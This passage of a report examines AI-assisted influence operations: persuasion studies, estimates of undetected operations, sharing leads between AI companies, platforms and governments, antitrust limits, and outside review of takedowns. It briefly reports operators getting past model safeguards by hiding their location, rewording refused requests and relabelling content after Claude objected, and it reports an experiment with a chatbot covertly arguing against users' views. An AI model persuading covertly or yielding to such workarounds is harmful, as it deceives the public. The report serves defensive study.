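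The study did not randomly assign exposure, so hidden differences between people could have masked an effect. It also could not detect a very small effect. An ordinary poll of 1,496 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and much smaller shifts can decide a close election. The study covered posts on Twitter, but not the agency's work on Facebook and Instagram or the effect of the emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked.

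*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot, a threat that did not exist in 2016. In an experiment with 3,160 people, the chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

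The experiment gives much better evidence of cause than the 2016 study, but it tested a different activity, in which the chatbot itself had the hidden purpose. In most of the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed, the operator knows what the model is writing, and the public sees the result on X or a fake news site. The experiment therefore cannot show how well such posts work. The effect might also have been small partly because the policy seldom came up in ordinary use.

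Other experiments confirm that conversation matters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points (41%) more persuasive than a fixed message by the same model, which implies an effect of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behavior.

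These participants had agreed to read or discuss a political argument, while a fake account has to attract attention before it can persuade anyone. If 10,000 people receive a post and only 20 read it, even a seven-point average effect on those readers would amount to changing one or two minds. The experiments are more relevant to operators who hold private conversations, as the person impersonating the Iranian activist did.

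Neither Eady and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues measured intimidation, which was the purpose of much of the Chinese activity against dissidents. An operation that frightens one journalist into silence has succeeded even if it changes no reader's mind. Average effects on ordinary people also can't show what happens when a forged document reaches a minister.

### Estimating the operations nobody found

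To know what share of influence operations it catches, a company needs to know how many exist, including those it hasn't found. Biologists face the same problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later take a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch is an estimate of the share of the lake's fish they marked.

Two companies could apply this method, called capture-recapture, to influence operations. The following figures are invented. Suppose one company finds 40 operations, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first company found 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If the second company's finds are typical of all operations, the first company found about 40% of the total:

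40 / (12 / 30) = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the companies found 58 different operations (40 + 30 − 12), so by this estimate about 42 escaped both. Because the overlap is only 12, the estimate is imprecise. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, a standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 65 to 129 operations in total.

The most doubtful assumption is that the companies search independently. Suppose the second company found six of the 12 shared operations only because the first had tipped it off. Without the tips, it would have found 24 operations, including six that the first company also found, and the estimate would be 40 × 24 / 6 = 160. Counting the tips as independent finds therefore lowers the estimated total and overstates the share of operations each company found.

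Such tips are common. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI told it about someone who had returned to OpenAI's services after a ban. Meta found accounts promoting the Burke Institute after receiving information from OpenAI. Sharing leads helps enforcement, but a company that wants to estimate the denominator has to record where each case came from.

Differences between operators also bias the estimate. Suppose there are 60 careless operations and 100 careful ones. Each company finds 30 of the 60 careless ones, including 15 that both find, and none of the careful ones. The calculation gives 30 × 30 / 15 = 60, which counts all the careless operations but none of the careful ones. This error is likely in practice because an operator who avoids detection at one company will often avoid it at another.

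Some errors inflate the estimate instead. An operator who uses only Claude can never appear on OpenAI's list, which reduces the overlap for reasons unrelated to detection. The overlap also shrinks if two companies give one operation different names and nobody notices the match. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as one operation. Meta removed many clusters separately before connecting them to Spamouflage, and those clusters could count as one case or as dozens.

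Published reports are not good enough for this calculation. OpenAI has exposed 30 operations and Anthropic has described ten, but Anthropic's recent cases were not typical of what it found. The companies would need to compare complete internal lists, including minor cases. Even then, the result would best be treated as a minimum for operations similar to those the companies already know how to find.

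### What AI adds to an operation

The number of operations that use AI does not show how much AI helped them. Anthropic calls this help "uplift", which its September 2026 report defines both as a boost in capability and as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". The report looks at uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. The definition appears in the section on hacking, which describes how quickly attackers broke into systems.

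Anthropic's influence cases contain many statements about uplift but no before-and-after figures. The company says Claude took one state-media employee's output "well beyond" what they could have produced alone, and that the Iranian institutions would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. Both claims are believable, but readers can't tell from them whether the employee produced twice as much or 20 times as much.

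An increase in capability is also different from an increase in harm. Without AI, LKM would have needed a large team of writers and translators to fill its fake news sites, but hardly anyone seems to have read the articles. If a writer goes from five articles a day to 50 and each article gets four readers, the audience grows tenfold, from 20 to 200, but is still tiny.

Dark Clark was almost the reverse. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. Lautman notes that the Social Research Center published more than 60 articles, many with original research by its local employees. Dark Clark received OpenAI's highest rating, but AI seems to have contributed little to its reach. OpenAI said that both it and the Iranian operation closely resembled operations from before the AI age.

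AI probably made more difference to the Iranian articles. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told Huo that it helped the operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. This is closer to what Anthropic means by depth, which is better work rather than more of it. Researchers could test this by giving people similar to the operators the same assignment with and without a model, then asking editors who did not know which articles were written with a model to decide what they would publish.

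The comparison also has to specify what the operator would have used instead. Claude may provide a large uplift over no AI but only a small one over an open-weight model. Anthropic's definition uses no AI as the baseline. Comparing Claude with another model is more useful for judging a ban, because most banned operators can switch to one.

### Measures a model provider could publish

NATO StratCom COE, a research center that studies strategic communications, found limited evidence for most responses to foreign manipulation other than fact-checking and media literacy. Model providers could improve on this with figures they can calculate from their own records:

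| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Days from an operator's first prohibited request to the ban | Leaves out operators who were never caught |
| Output before the ban | Articles, posts or personas the model produced in that time | Volume is a poor guide to audience |
| Return rate | Share of banned operators seen again within six months | Counts only the returns the company notices |
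| Audience of matched posts | Typical views and engagement of posts traced to the model | Covers only posts that investigators can match |
| Seeded-test catch rate | Share of staged operations that the normal process finds | Staged operations may be easier to find than real ones |

Time to detection would show how much an operator can do before a company intervenes. Antoniuk reports that the earliest known article by the fake Iranian journalists appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, about 15 months later. Readers cannot calculate the detection time from these dates without knowing when the operators began using ChatGPT. OpenAI would know this from its logs, at least for the accounts it found. Companies should report the longest case as well as the median, because a median alone would hide the worst failures.

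The return rate should count people or organizations, not accounts, or the Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts would look like 28 returns. A falling rate could mean that banned operators have given up, moved to a competitor or learned to hide. The Kenyan case involved both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a rate based on one company's services would miss some of the movement between companies.

In a seeded test, the company knows the total number of operations because it creates them itself. Staff or outside testers would open accounts, request the kinds of personas and posts that real operators want, and see whether investigators found the operations without being told. If investigators found 18 of 30, the catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 75%. To avoid deceiving the public, the testers would not publish the material, so the test could not measure whether investigators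 would have found an operation through its published posts.

The result also depends on who designs the test. If staff copy last year's cases, the test will mostly measure whether the company can catch last year's operators. Some testers should therefore be people who have never seen the company's detection rules, and the company should report their results separately. It should also report how many ordinary accounts its investigators wrongly suspected during the test, since a team could catch all 30 operations by flagging everyone who writes about politics.

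## Sharing leads between companies and with governments

In September 2017, according to François and douek, Twitter matched 22 of the roughly 450 Internet Research Agency accounts that Facebook had shared to accounts on its own platform. That was only 5% of the list, but Twitter said at the time that the matches had led it to another 179 related accounts. By January 2018 it had attributed 3,814 accounts to the agency, some of which it later reassigned to Venezuela. Not all of that growth came from Facebook's list, since Twitter had other leads too.

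Facebook could see only its own service, so Twitter had to work out for itself which of its users were the same people. Pinterest also investigated that autumn and found that the Russian operators did not appear to have posted there directly. Ordinary users had copied the agency's material from Facebook and other services. Removing everyone who posted a matching image would have punished people the operation had fooled.

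### What a lead contains

A lead can include traces of an operation, samples of its content, and a judgment about who is behind it. The recipient has to follow up on each of these differently.

| What the sender shares | Example | What the recipient can do | What it still has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat indicator | A domain, an account name, or the identifier that connected LKM's fake news sites | Search its own records for the same trace | Whether a matching account belongs to the operation or just shared a link |
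| Sample | A post, an image or a set of near-identical comments | Search for copies and rewritten versions | Whether the people posting them are operators |
| Assessment | A statement that people linked to Chinese law enforcement ran the network | Decide how urgently to investigate | The evidence, which the sender may not be free to reveal |

It helps to keep account names separate from the assessment of who runs the accounts, because the names can be useful even if the assessment is wrong. Twitter wrongly attributed 228 Venezuelan accounts to Russia's Internet Research Agency, but the account names could still have helped another platform find a troll farm.

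The recipient also has to apply its own rules, which may differ from the sender's. A company that removed everything on another company's list would adopt that company's rules and repeat its mistakes.

Investigators can share leads privately with each other or publish them. Meta does both, and keeps a public repository of threat indicators on GitHub, a website where programmers share files. Small services and researchers can use the repository without knowing anyone at Meta. But the people running influence operations can use it too, and readers are not obliged to act on it.

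### What platforms did with Meta's lists

In August 2023, Meta published a report on Spamouflage and several smaller operations, naming hundreds of domains and accounts across 16 platforms. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, found that a week later 11 of those platforms had removed none of the named accounts on their services. X had removed 10%, Medium 40%, TikTok 62% and Reddit 95%. TikTok's figure was lower until critical coverage in the Guardian prompted it to suspend more accounts.

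The Alliance concluded that the companies lacked either the ability or the will to cooperate. A week is a short time to repeat an investigation, and many of the platforms that took no action hosted only a handful of accounts, few of which had any audience. But Reddit's result suggests that a week was enough for a company that made the work a priority. Reddit had 62 accounts to check, more than any other platform, and left up only two accounts and a community with a single user.

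X had much longer to act on Meta's next report, published on November 30, 2023. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*, an analysis from 2024, followed the 90 X accounts that Meta named in it:

| Date | What X had done |
|---|---|
| February 16, 2024, when the Washington Post reported that the networks were still on X | Removed four accounts |
| About 12 days later | Suspended 81 more |
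| April 25, 2024 | Left five active: one Chinese, one Russian and all three Iranian |

The Stanford researchers allowed that X may have disagreed with Meta, failed to confirm its findings, or restricted the accounts in ways outsiders could not see. The suspensions after the article make the first two explanations less likely for those 81 accounts, unless X found new evidence in the same fortnight. X may also have thought the network too small to matter, since the 85 Chinese accounts had 5,739 followers between them.

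Meta's list could have led X to more accounts, as Facebook's list had led Twitter to more in 2017. The Chinese accounts had taken profile photos from real people's LinkedIn pages and posted identical messages. Nine of them claimed to be in Nashville, Arkansas, a town of just over 4,000 people. Using only public information, the researchers found another 21 accounts that behaved the same way. X suspended 11 of those around the time it suspended the accounts Meta had named, but the other ten were still active that spring.

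Indicators also go out of date. Meta's list included @PeopleSayNews, the Telegram channel of a Russian media brand. Its operators had told subscribers on October 12, seven weeks before Meta published the list, that the channel was moving to a new address. Anyone who searched only for the exact name would have found an abandoned channel.

Both checks covered leads that Meta had published, so they cannot show how platforms respond to leads shared privately, which can include evidence the sender would not publish. The Stanford researchers suspected that companies were exchanging less information directly than they once had, but could not confirm it.

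### Tips from governments

Governments can learn about an operation from informants or intercepted messages, which companies do not have. In 2020, the FBI told Facebook about the activities outside Facebook of PeaceData, the Internet Research Agency's fake news website. The company then used its own records to find 13 accounts and two pages. Companies also give evidence to governments. When the US Justice Department indicted the Internet Research Agency in February 2018, it credited Facebook, Oath, PayPal and Twitter with "exceptional cooperation".

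A government may also have its own reasons for reporting an operation, as France did when it sent Facebook tips about Russian activity in Africa. In December 2020, Facebook removed a network linked to the French military along with Russian networks, and said it was the first time it had seen two such campaigns engage with each other. French and Russian accounts in the Central African Republic had befriended one another, argued in the comments and accused each other of being fake.

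Even if every tip is accurate, the government chooses what to report, so a platform that investigated only the accounts in its tips would remove the government's opponents and leave the government's own operation running. Facebook avoided this here by acting against both sides. A company that receives a tip can guard against this by examining the whole dispute, including accounts that agree with the government that sent the tip.

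### The censorship dispute

Critics in the US object more broadly that, although the First Amendment prevents the government from censoring lawful speech, officials might achieve the same result by pressuring a platform. A warning can have this effect without requesting anything. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned Facebook about a possible Russian operation involving Joe Biden's family. When the New York Post published a story based on Hunter Biden's laptop, Facebook had no indicator tying the story to Russia, but it acted on a general assessment and temporarily limited the story's spread while waiting for fact-checkers. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Congress in August 2024 that the story had not been Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it.

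Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued the federal government in 2022 over its contacts with platforms, mostly about COVID-19 and elections. In July 2023, a federal judge barred many officials from pressing platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that the White House, the FBI and others had probably violated the First Amendment.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* to throw out the order. The majority held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not shown that pressure from a particular official had led a platform to restrict their posts, or was likely to do so again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often started before the officials contacted them. The Court did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, wrote that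 the White House had coerced Facebook and that at least one plaintiff had shown she was harmed.

A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the Court had unanimously restated that officials may try to persuade a private company to suppress speech they dislike, but may not threaten it to make it do so. Defenders of government tips say that most of them are lawful under this rule, and point out that platforms often declined to act on them. An FBI agent testified that in 2020 platforms took down about half of the election posts the bureau flagged. Critics cite the same figure as evidence that the FBI succeeded half the time.

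The critics' case is strongest where officials complained about Americans' opinions on vaccines, and weakest where the FBI identified foreign operators behind false names. The two can overlap because a foreign network may repeat what many Americans sincerely believe, as the Chinese posts about data centers did. A government can lower the risk by naming specific accounts, explaining why it thinks they are foreign, and leaving the decision to the company. If it also published how many tips it sent and how many the companies rejected, outsiders could see whether the companies were deciding for themselves.

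The lawsuit affected sharing long before the Supreme Court ruled. Meta disclosed in November 2023 that the federal government had stopped passing on information about foreign election interference in July, the month of the first order. The FBI resumed in 2024, under procedures meant to make clear that companies could decide for themselves. Then the second Trump administration, which regarded much of this work as censorship, closed most of the channels:

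| US government body | Its role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated foreign operations and passed leads to platforms | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Worked with election officials and companies on election threats | It put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave in February 2025 |
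| State Department office on foreign information manipulation | Tracked operations aimed at other countries | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordinated the work of the intelligence agencies | Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 that she would wind it down |

The US government still shares information about hacking. According to a July news item from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), the White House has announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which will collect reports of cyber threats and send out warnings and software fixes. An American company that finds a Russian influence network now has fewer government contacts to report it to than a company that finds a Russian hack.

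### Two tips to Anthropic

Model providers joined this system as government's role in it was shrinking. Two of Anthropic's cases from September 2026 began with outside tips. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to its service after a ban. Anthropic then opened its own investigation into suspected coordinated inauthentic behavior and found someone using Claude to mass-produce political tweets.

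The operator chose the topics, talking points and hashtags, then had Claude write or polish the tweets. In several sessions, Claude also put the tweets in a small tool with a button to copy them all. The tweets praised the energy minister, claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election, and singled out the politicians Rigathi Gachagua and Uhuru Kenyatta.

Anthropic could use OpenAI's tip to decide where to look, but a ban at one company does not prove a violation at another. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic had the operator's instructions to make the tweets look spontaneous, and it found clusters of fake accounts promoting the minister. It removed the operator's account and built detection around the operator's habits. For most of its influence cases, Anthropic either lists indicators in its report or says that it shared them. It does neither for the Kenyan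 case, although a platform would have needed indicators to find the accounts that posted the tweets.

The other tip came from civil society. All Eyes on Wagner, a project of the research group INPACT, had been investigating Radio Lengo Songo, Wagner's station in the Central African Republic. Its work led Anthropic to a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, who used Claude to run much of the station's daily output.

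Anthropic alone might have struggled to find this user, because most of the material read like the work of a local journalist and much of the rest looked like office administration. The user had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", then scored staff articles and asked which employees to fire. When Claude objected to the political part of the scoring, the user kept it under a neutral name. The station also got its material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training program for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime.

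Someone who already knew who ran the station could see what these documents were for. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, the successor to Wagner's influence network, and judged that the user was its local media coordinator. All Eyes on Wagner also confirmed the identities of those involved. This confirmation didn't rely on Claude's logs, but it came from the group whose reporting had started the investigation, so a mistake in that reporting could have affected both the investigation and the confirmation. Having a second group check the names would reduce that risk.

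Public reports can also serve as tips. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a report by Anthropic had helped it connect an operation on Claude to A2Z, the Azerbaijan-focused operation that OpenAI had banned in 2024. The operation on Claude was almost certainly the one with 100 personas, because Anthropic had published no other influence case by then. The same actor had therefore used both companies' models, and the connection became public more than a year after OpenAI's ban.

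Private sharing could be faster, but the two companies need something they can both search for. An email address, a payment record or an unusual template might appear in both companies' data. The name of a Facebook page will help a model provider only if a user mentions it in conversation. Conversations are the most revealing evidence but the hardest to share without exposing private information, especially if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

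### What the Frontier Model Forum agreement covers

OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that they founded with Google and Microsoft in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, lists the companies taking part as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It calls the scope "deliberately narrow" and says that anything they share must fall into one of three categories:

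- **Vulnerabilities**, meaning flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them. Members may share information about the people responsible and the methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models acting autonomously.

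None of these mentions influence operations. The examples are not exhaustive, so some influence cases might qualify in part, but the fit is poor:

| Case | Closest category | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan operator who returned after a ban | Threats | Only if members treat a banned user's new account as unauthorized access |
| Iranian institutions that hid their location to use Claude | Threats | More plausibly, because they evaded a block on their country |
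| Malaysian operators who reworded refused requests | Vulnerabilities | The wording might, but not the thousand fake accounts |
| LKM's fake news sites | None | Probably not, since the agency used an ordinary account to write articles |

The brief lets members use what they receive to improve systems that detect "potential misuse". That line is in a list of permitted uses, so it limits what a recipient may do with shared information and does not add a category of information to share. The agreement is therefore mainly about attacks on models and the most dangerous things models might help people do, neither of which includes using a model as intended to write deceptive tweets.

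The Frontier Model Forum says it keeps the scope narrow because a focused agreement brings together the teams who work on a problem, while a vague one can overwhelm them with information they cannot use. Its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It does not give the number of leads they shared or how often recipients acted on them, which is what the two checks on Meta's lists were meant to measure.

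Members have also used the Forum against a commercial threat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own. Distillation fits the threats category far better than fake tweets do, and it costs the companies money. A Kenyan voter who reads a fake tweet is usually not their customer, so the companies have less commercial reason to build a similar channel for influence operations.

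The Forum says its categories are what it covers "at this stage", and it plans to try sharing with other AI companies and to explore exchanges with governments. For influence operations, it would be more useful to add the services where the posts end up. Meta and Google run some of those, but X, TikTok and Telegram do not take part. Members can still share leads outside the agreement, and Anthropic does not say which channel OpenAI used for the Kenyan tip.

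### Whether antitrust law gets in the way

A company that shares a lead about an operator may also be giving a competitor information about a customer. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. If OpenAI passes on an account's traces and Anthropic investigates and decides for itself, there is little to challenge. An agreement to ban everyone on a shared list would be riskier because it could look like a boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. An advertising agency listed by mistake would have a reason to sue. Having the recipient repeat the investigation therefore offers some legal protection as well as guarding against errors.

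Uncertainty about antitrust law may still make companies cautious. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety, including by sharing information, even when the benefits are clear. CEI, a free-market advocacy group, notes that the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, in the final weeks of the Biden administration and did not replace them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

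The issue became more pressing that September, when four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and the leaders of the other three companies had responded favorably the same day. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies did not need to wait for one.

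The suit is about the pace of development, and nothing reported about it concerns threat indicators. Huamani (2026) writes that the plaintiffs object only to competitors agreeing to slow down, not to a company choosing to do so on its own. By the same reasoning, they would have little objection to a company that received a tip and decided for itself what to do.

Expert opinion points the same way, though also indirectly. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust specialists whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected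 engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. If an agreement to delay products doesn't need an exemption from antitrust law, an exchange of domain names should be even less likely to need one.

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks sought to give companies more certainty by introducing the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would protect companies that share information in good faith about certain AI security risks. According to a summary from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), current law protects sharing information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for AI threats. Google supports the bill.

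The bill would protect few leads about influence operations, which its list of risks does not mention. The closest clause covers AI that a "covered nation" has weaponized or deployed in a way that poses a significant threat to national security. The covered nations are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so an Iranian state institution might qualify if the threat were serious enough. The Kenyan marketer, the French agency and the Bangladeshi operator would not. A company that relied on the exemption would also have to prove that it had acted almost entirely for security purposes, and the exemption for sharing information does not permit boycotts.

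The prospects for an antitrust exemption are uncertain. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has since questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October, the administration criticized the companies' request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

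Companies that only want to exchange leads would do better to ask for that separately. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Model providers and platforms could submit a plan that lists the indicators they would share, bars any discussion of prices or products, and lets each company decide its own bans. A favorable letter would reassure their lawyers about a government challenge, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

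## What outsiders can check

Between 2018 and 2022, Twitter gave outsiders more material for checking its takedowns than any other platform. On October 17, 2018, it published 3,613 accounts it had linked to the Internet Research Agency and 770 it had linked to a second operation, possibly from Iran. Twitter's *Retrospective Review* (2019) reports that the release included more than 10 million tweets, the earliest from 2009. By early 2022, the archive held 37 datasets from 17 countries, with more than 200 million posts.

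### From a public archive to a members' list

In the public version of its archive, Twitter encoded the names and user IDs of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers. Researchers could follow an account over time even without knowing its name. X still offers the archive on its website.

Selected research groups received the data early and without the codes. In September 2021, for example, Twitter gave the Stanford Internet Observatory data on eight takedowns, and Twitter released that data to the public in December. The public could therefore read an independent analysis as soon as the data came out. But François and douek point out that platforms never explained how they chose these groups. A group that depends on a company for data also has a reason not to antagonize that company.

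In 2022, Twitter replaced new public releases with the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, which researchers had to apply to join. Members had to hold a position at a university, news organization or nonprofit, have experience with large datasets, and have a plan for keeping the data secure. Twitter excluded anyone who intended to pass the data to a government. In August, it shared 15 datasets with members, including one on a network that promoted the pro-Kremlin site NewsFront, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Pro-Kremlin Twitter Network Takes Aim at Ukraine and COVID-19*. The consortium gave more researchers the full data, but everyone else lost access to new datasets.

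### What the reviewers changed

Stanford's team published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. DiResta, who was its research manager, writes that the team's evidence supported a platform's description of a network in some cases but not others.

An outside researcher also helped Twitter correct its attribution of 228 Venezuelan accounts to Russia. Twitter said that after it released more data on January 31, 2019, the researcher gave it information that exposed the mistake, and that its own investigation then found further evidence.

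In 2022, reviewers qualified the platforms' account of the pro-Western network that Twitter had tentatively traced to the US and Britain. DiResta and Perrino (2022), in *U.S. Influence Operations*, explain that the data mixed several kinds of activity:

- Some accounts belonged to websites that openly disclosed their US military backing. Their web domains went back to a Pentagon program that Congress had stopped funding in 2014.
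- Some promoted websites with the same disclosure, but did not always make the connection clear on their own profiles.
- Others used invented people and sham news outlets, with no disclosure at all.

The researchers could not firmly connect the covert accounts to the military websites, although the accounts promoted some of them. *Unheard Voice* (2022) therefore covered only the covert accounts and did not name an operator. Treating the whole dataset as one secret Pentagon operation would have been a mistake, because part of it was run openly and Meta had not yet publicly linked the rest to the US military. The Washington Post reported that the researchers' analysis had prompted a Pentagon review of such operations.

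A takedown can also include an operation's victims. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of June 2020 Twitter takedowns linked to China, Russia and Turkey* (2020) examined 7,340 accounts that Twitter attributed to the youth wing of Turkey's ruling party. Some belonged to organizations that criticized the government. Twitter said it removed these accounts because the network had taken them over. A reader who saw only the total would have mistaken these organizations for part of the operation.

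The platforms shared only accounts they had already caught, so reviewers could learn little from the data about what the platforms had missed. SC Magazine's *Report details social media takedown of pro-Western influence campaign* adds that the Twitter and Meta datasets left out technical details of the investigations, which the Stanford researchers said limited their analysis. The reviewers could check what the accounts had posted but not who had logged in to them.

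### How outside review came apart

In June 2022, Twitter signed a voluntary agreement with the EU that included sharing data on disinformation with researchers. Four months later, Musk took over the company. Dang (2023) reports in *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law* that nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees who had worked on Twitter's research consortium then left. By then, the consortium had accepted about 50 researchers, and Twitter had been preparing at least a dozen more datasets.

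Two members told Dang that Twitter had not formally closed the program but had sent them nothing for at least two months. Stanford no longer had anyone to contact at the company. X still describes the consortium in the present tense, on a page where it makes no promises about how often members will receive data. Because Twitter shared the data voluntarily, it could stop without announcing or explaining the decision.

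The researchers were under pressure too. Republicans in Congress accused the Stanford Internet Observatory of helping the government censor Americans, mainly over a project on election rumors called the Election Integrity Partnership. DiResta, who helped run the partnership and is a party to the dispute, writes that it received 15 tips from a State Department center and thought nine were worth passing to a platform. By her account, the group rejected a good share of what the government sent it.

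Conservative groups sued the observatory or its researchers three times, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, and Stanford spent millions of dollars on legal defense. A House committee demanded documents and published the names of students who had worked on the research. Alex Stamos, the observatory's director and Facebook's former security chief, left in November 2023, and Stanford did not renew DiResta's contract in June 2024.

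Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory. In Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024), a spokesperson said the observatory's work would continue under new leadership, including research on child safety, a journal and a conference. But Platformer reported that the lab would no longer study elections, and the takedown analyses ended that year. This kind of review needs both data and researchers, and most of both were gone by mid-2024.

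### Private prompts and public posts

Twitter could publish so much partly because the posts in its archive had already been public. François and douek add that most of the accounts were fake, which eased the privacy concerns that platforms often raise about disclosure.

A model provider's best evidence is operators' conversations with the model, which are much more sensitive than public posts. They come from a real person, even when the personas are fake, and they contain information about the operation's targets. The user whom Anthropic linked to the UAE compiled dossiers on UN experts, and the Chinese police reports that ChatGPT edited described the harassment of dissidents. An open archive of these conversations would give that material to anyone who wanted to continue the harassment.

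Publishing a user's conversations by mistake would also do more damage than wrongly including someone in Twitter's archive, because the tweets were already public, while Anthropic would be exposing things the user had never meant anyone to read. Deleting names would not fully solve the problem, since a job history or a description of a small town can identify a person just as well.

### Four ways to open the files

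These risks rule out a public archive of prompts, but outsiders can check a provider's work without one. Suppose a provider bans 40 influence operations in a year and describes nine of them.

| Method | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted case files | Whether the evidence supports the nine published accounts | Whether the other 31 were similar |
| Vetted researchers in a secure setting | How all 40 compare, and whether the nine are typical | Which operations the company missed |
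| Audit of the detection process | Whether investigators followed the rules and treated similar cases alike | Which operations the company missed |
| Planted test accounts | How many staged operations the company catches | Whether its real bans were justified |

In a redacted case file, the company would attach the evidence for each claim in its public report. In the UAE case, the evidence might be the lines of the doctrine file that named the intended readers, with private details blacked out. Outsiders could then judge whether "UAE-directed" or "linked to UAE officials" was the better description. The weakness is that the company decides what to black out, so an independent reader could compare a few randomly chosen files with the originals.

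Secure access would let researchers study conversations without taking copies away. It could work as follows:

1. A researcher submits a question, such as whether the company publishes foreign operations more often than domestic ones.
2. An independent body approves the project. Twitter selected its consortium's members itself, which left it free to exclude critics.
3. The researcher works on a locked-down computer, starting with summaries and opening full conversations only where the question requires it.
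4. Someone checks the results for private information before they leave the system.

The third step would also protect the researchers. Congress could demand documents from Stanford because Stanford had them, but researchers who never hold the conversations cannot be forced to hand them over. The company would still hold these private conversations, however, and strangers would still read them. A sensible start would be to give researchers access only to conversations from banned accounts whose owners have exhausted their appeals.

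An auditor could check for wrongful bans with a fairly small sample. Suppose the company banned several thousand accounts and the auditor reviews 60 of them at random. If all 60 bans were justified, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the bans were mistakes, because a higher error rate would probably have produced at least one mistake in the sample (0.95 to the power of 60 is about 0.05). The auditor could also compare how long the company took to act against different governments. That comparison might have exposed Facebook's delays in Honduras and Kashmir.

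The same method is almost useless for finding operators the company missed. If 100 operators are hidden among 10 million accounts, an auditor would have to read the conversations of about 100,000 randomly sampled accounts to expect to find one.

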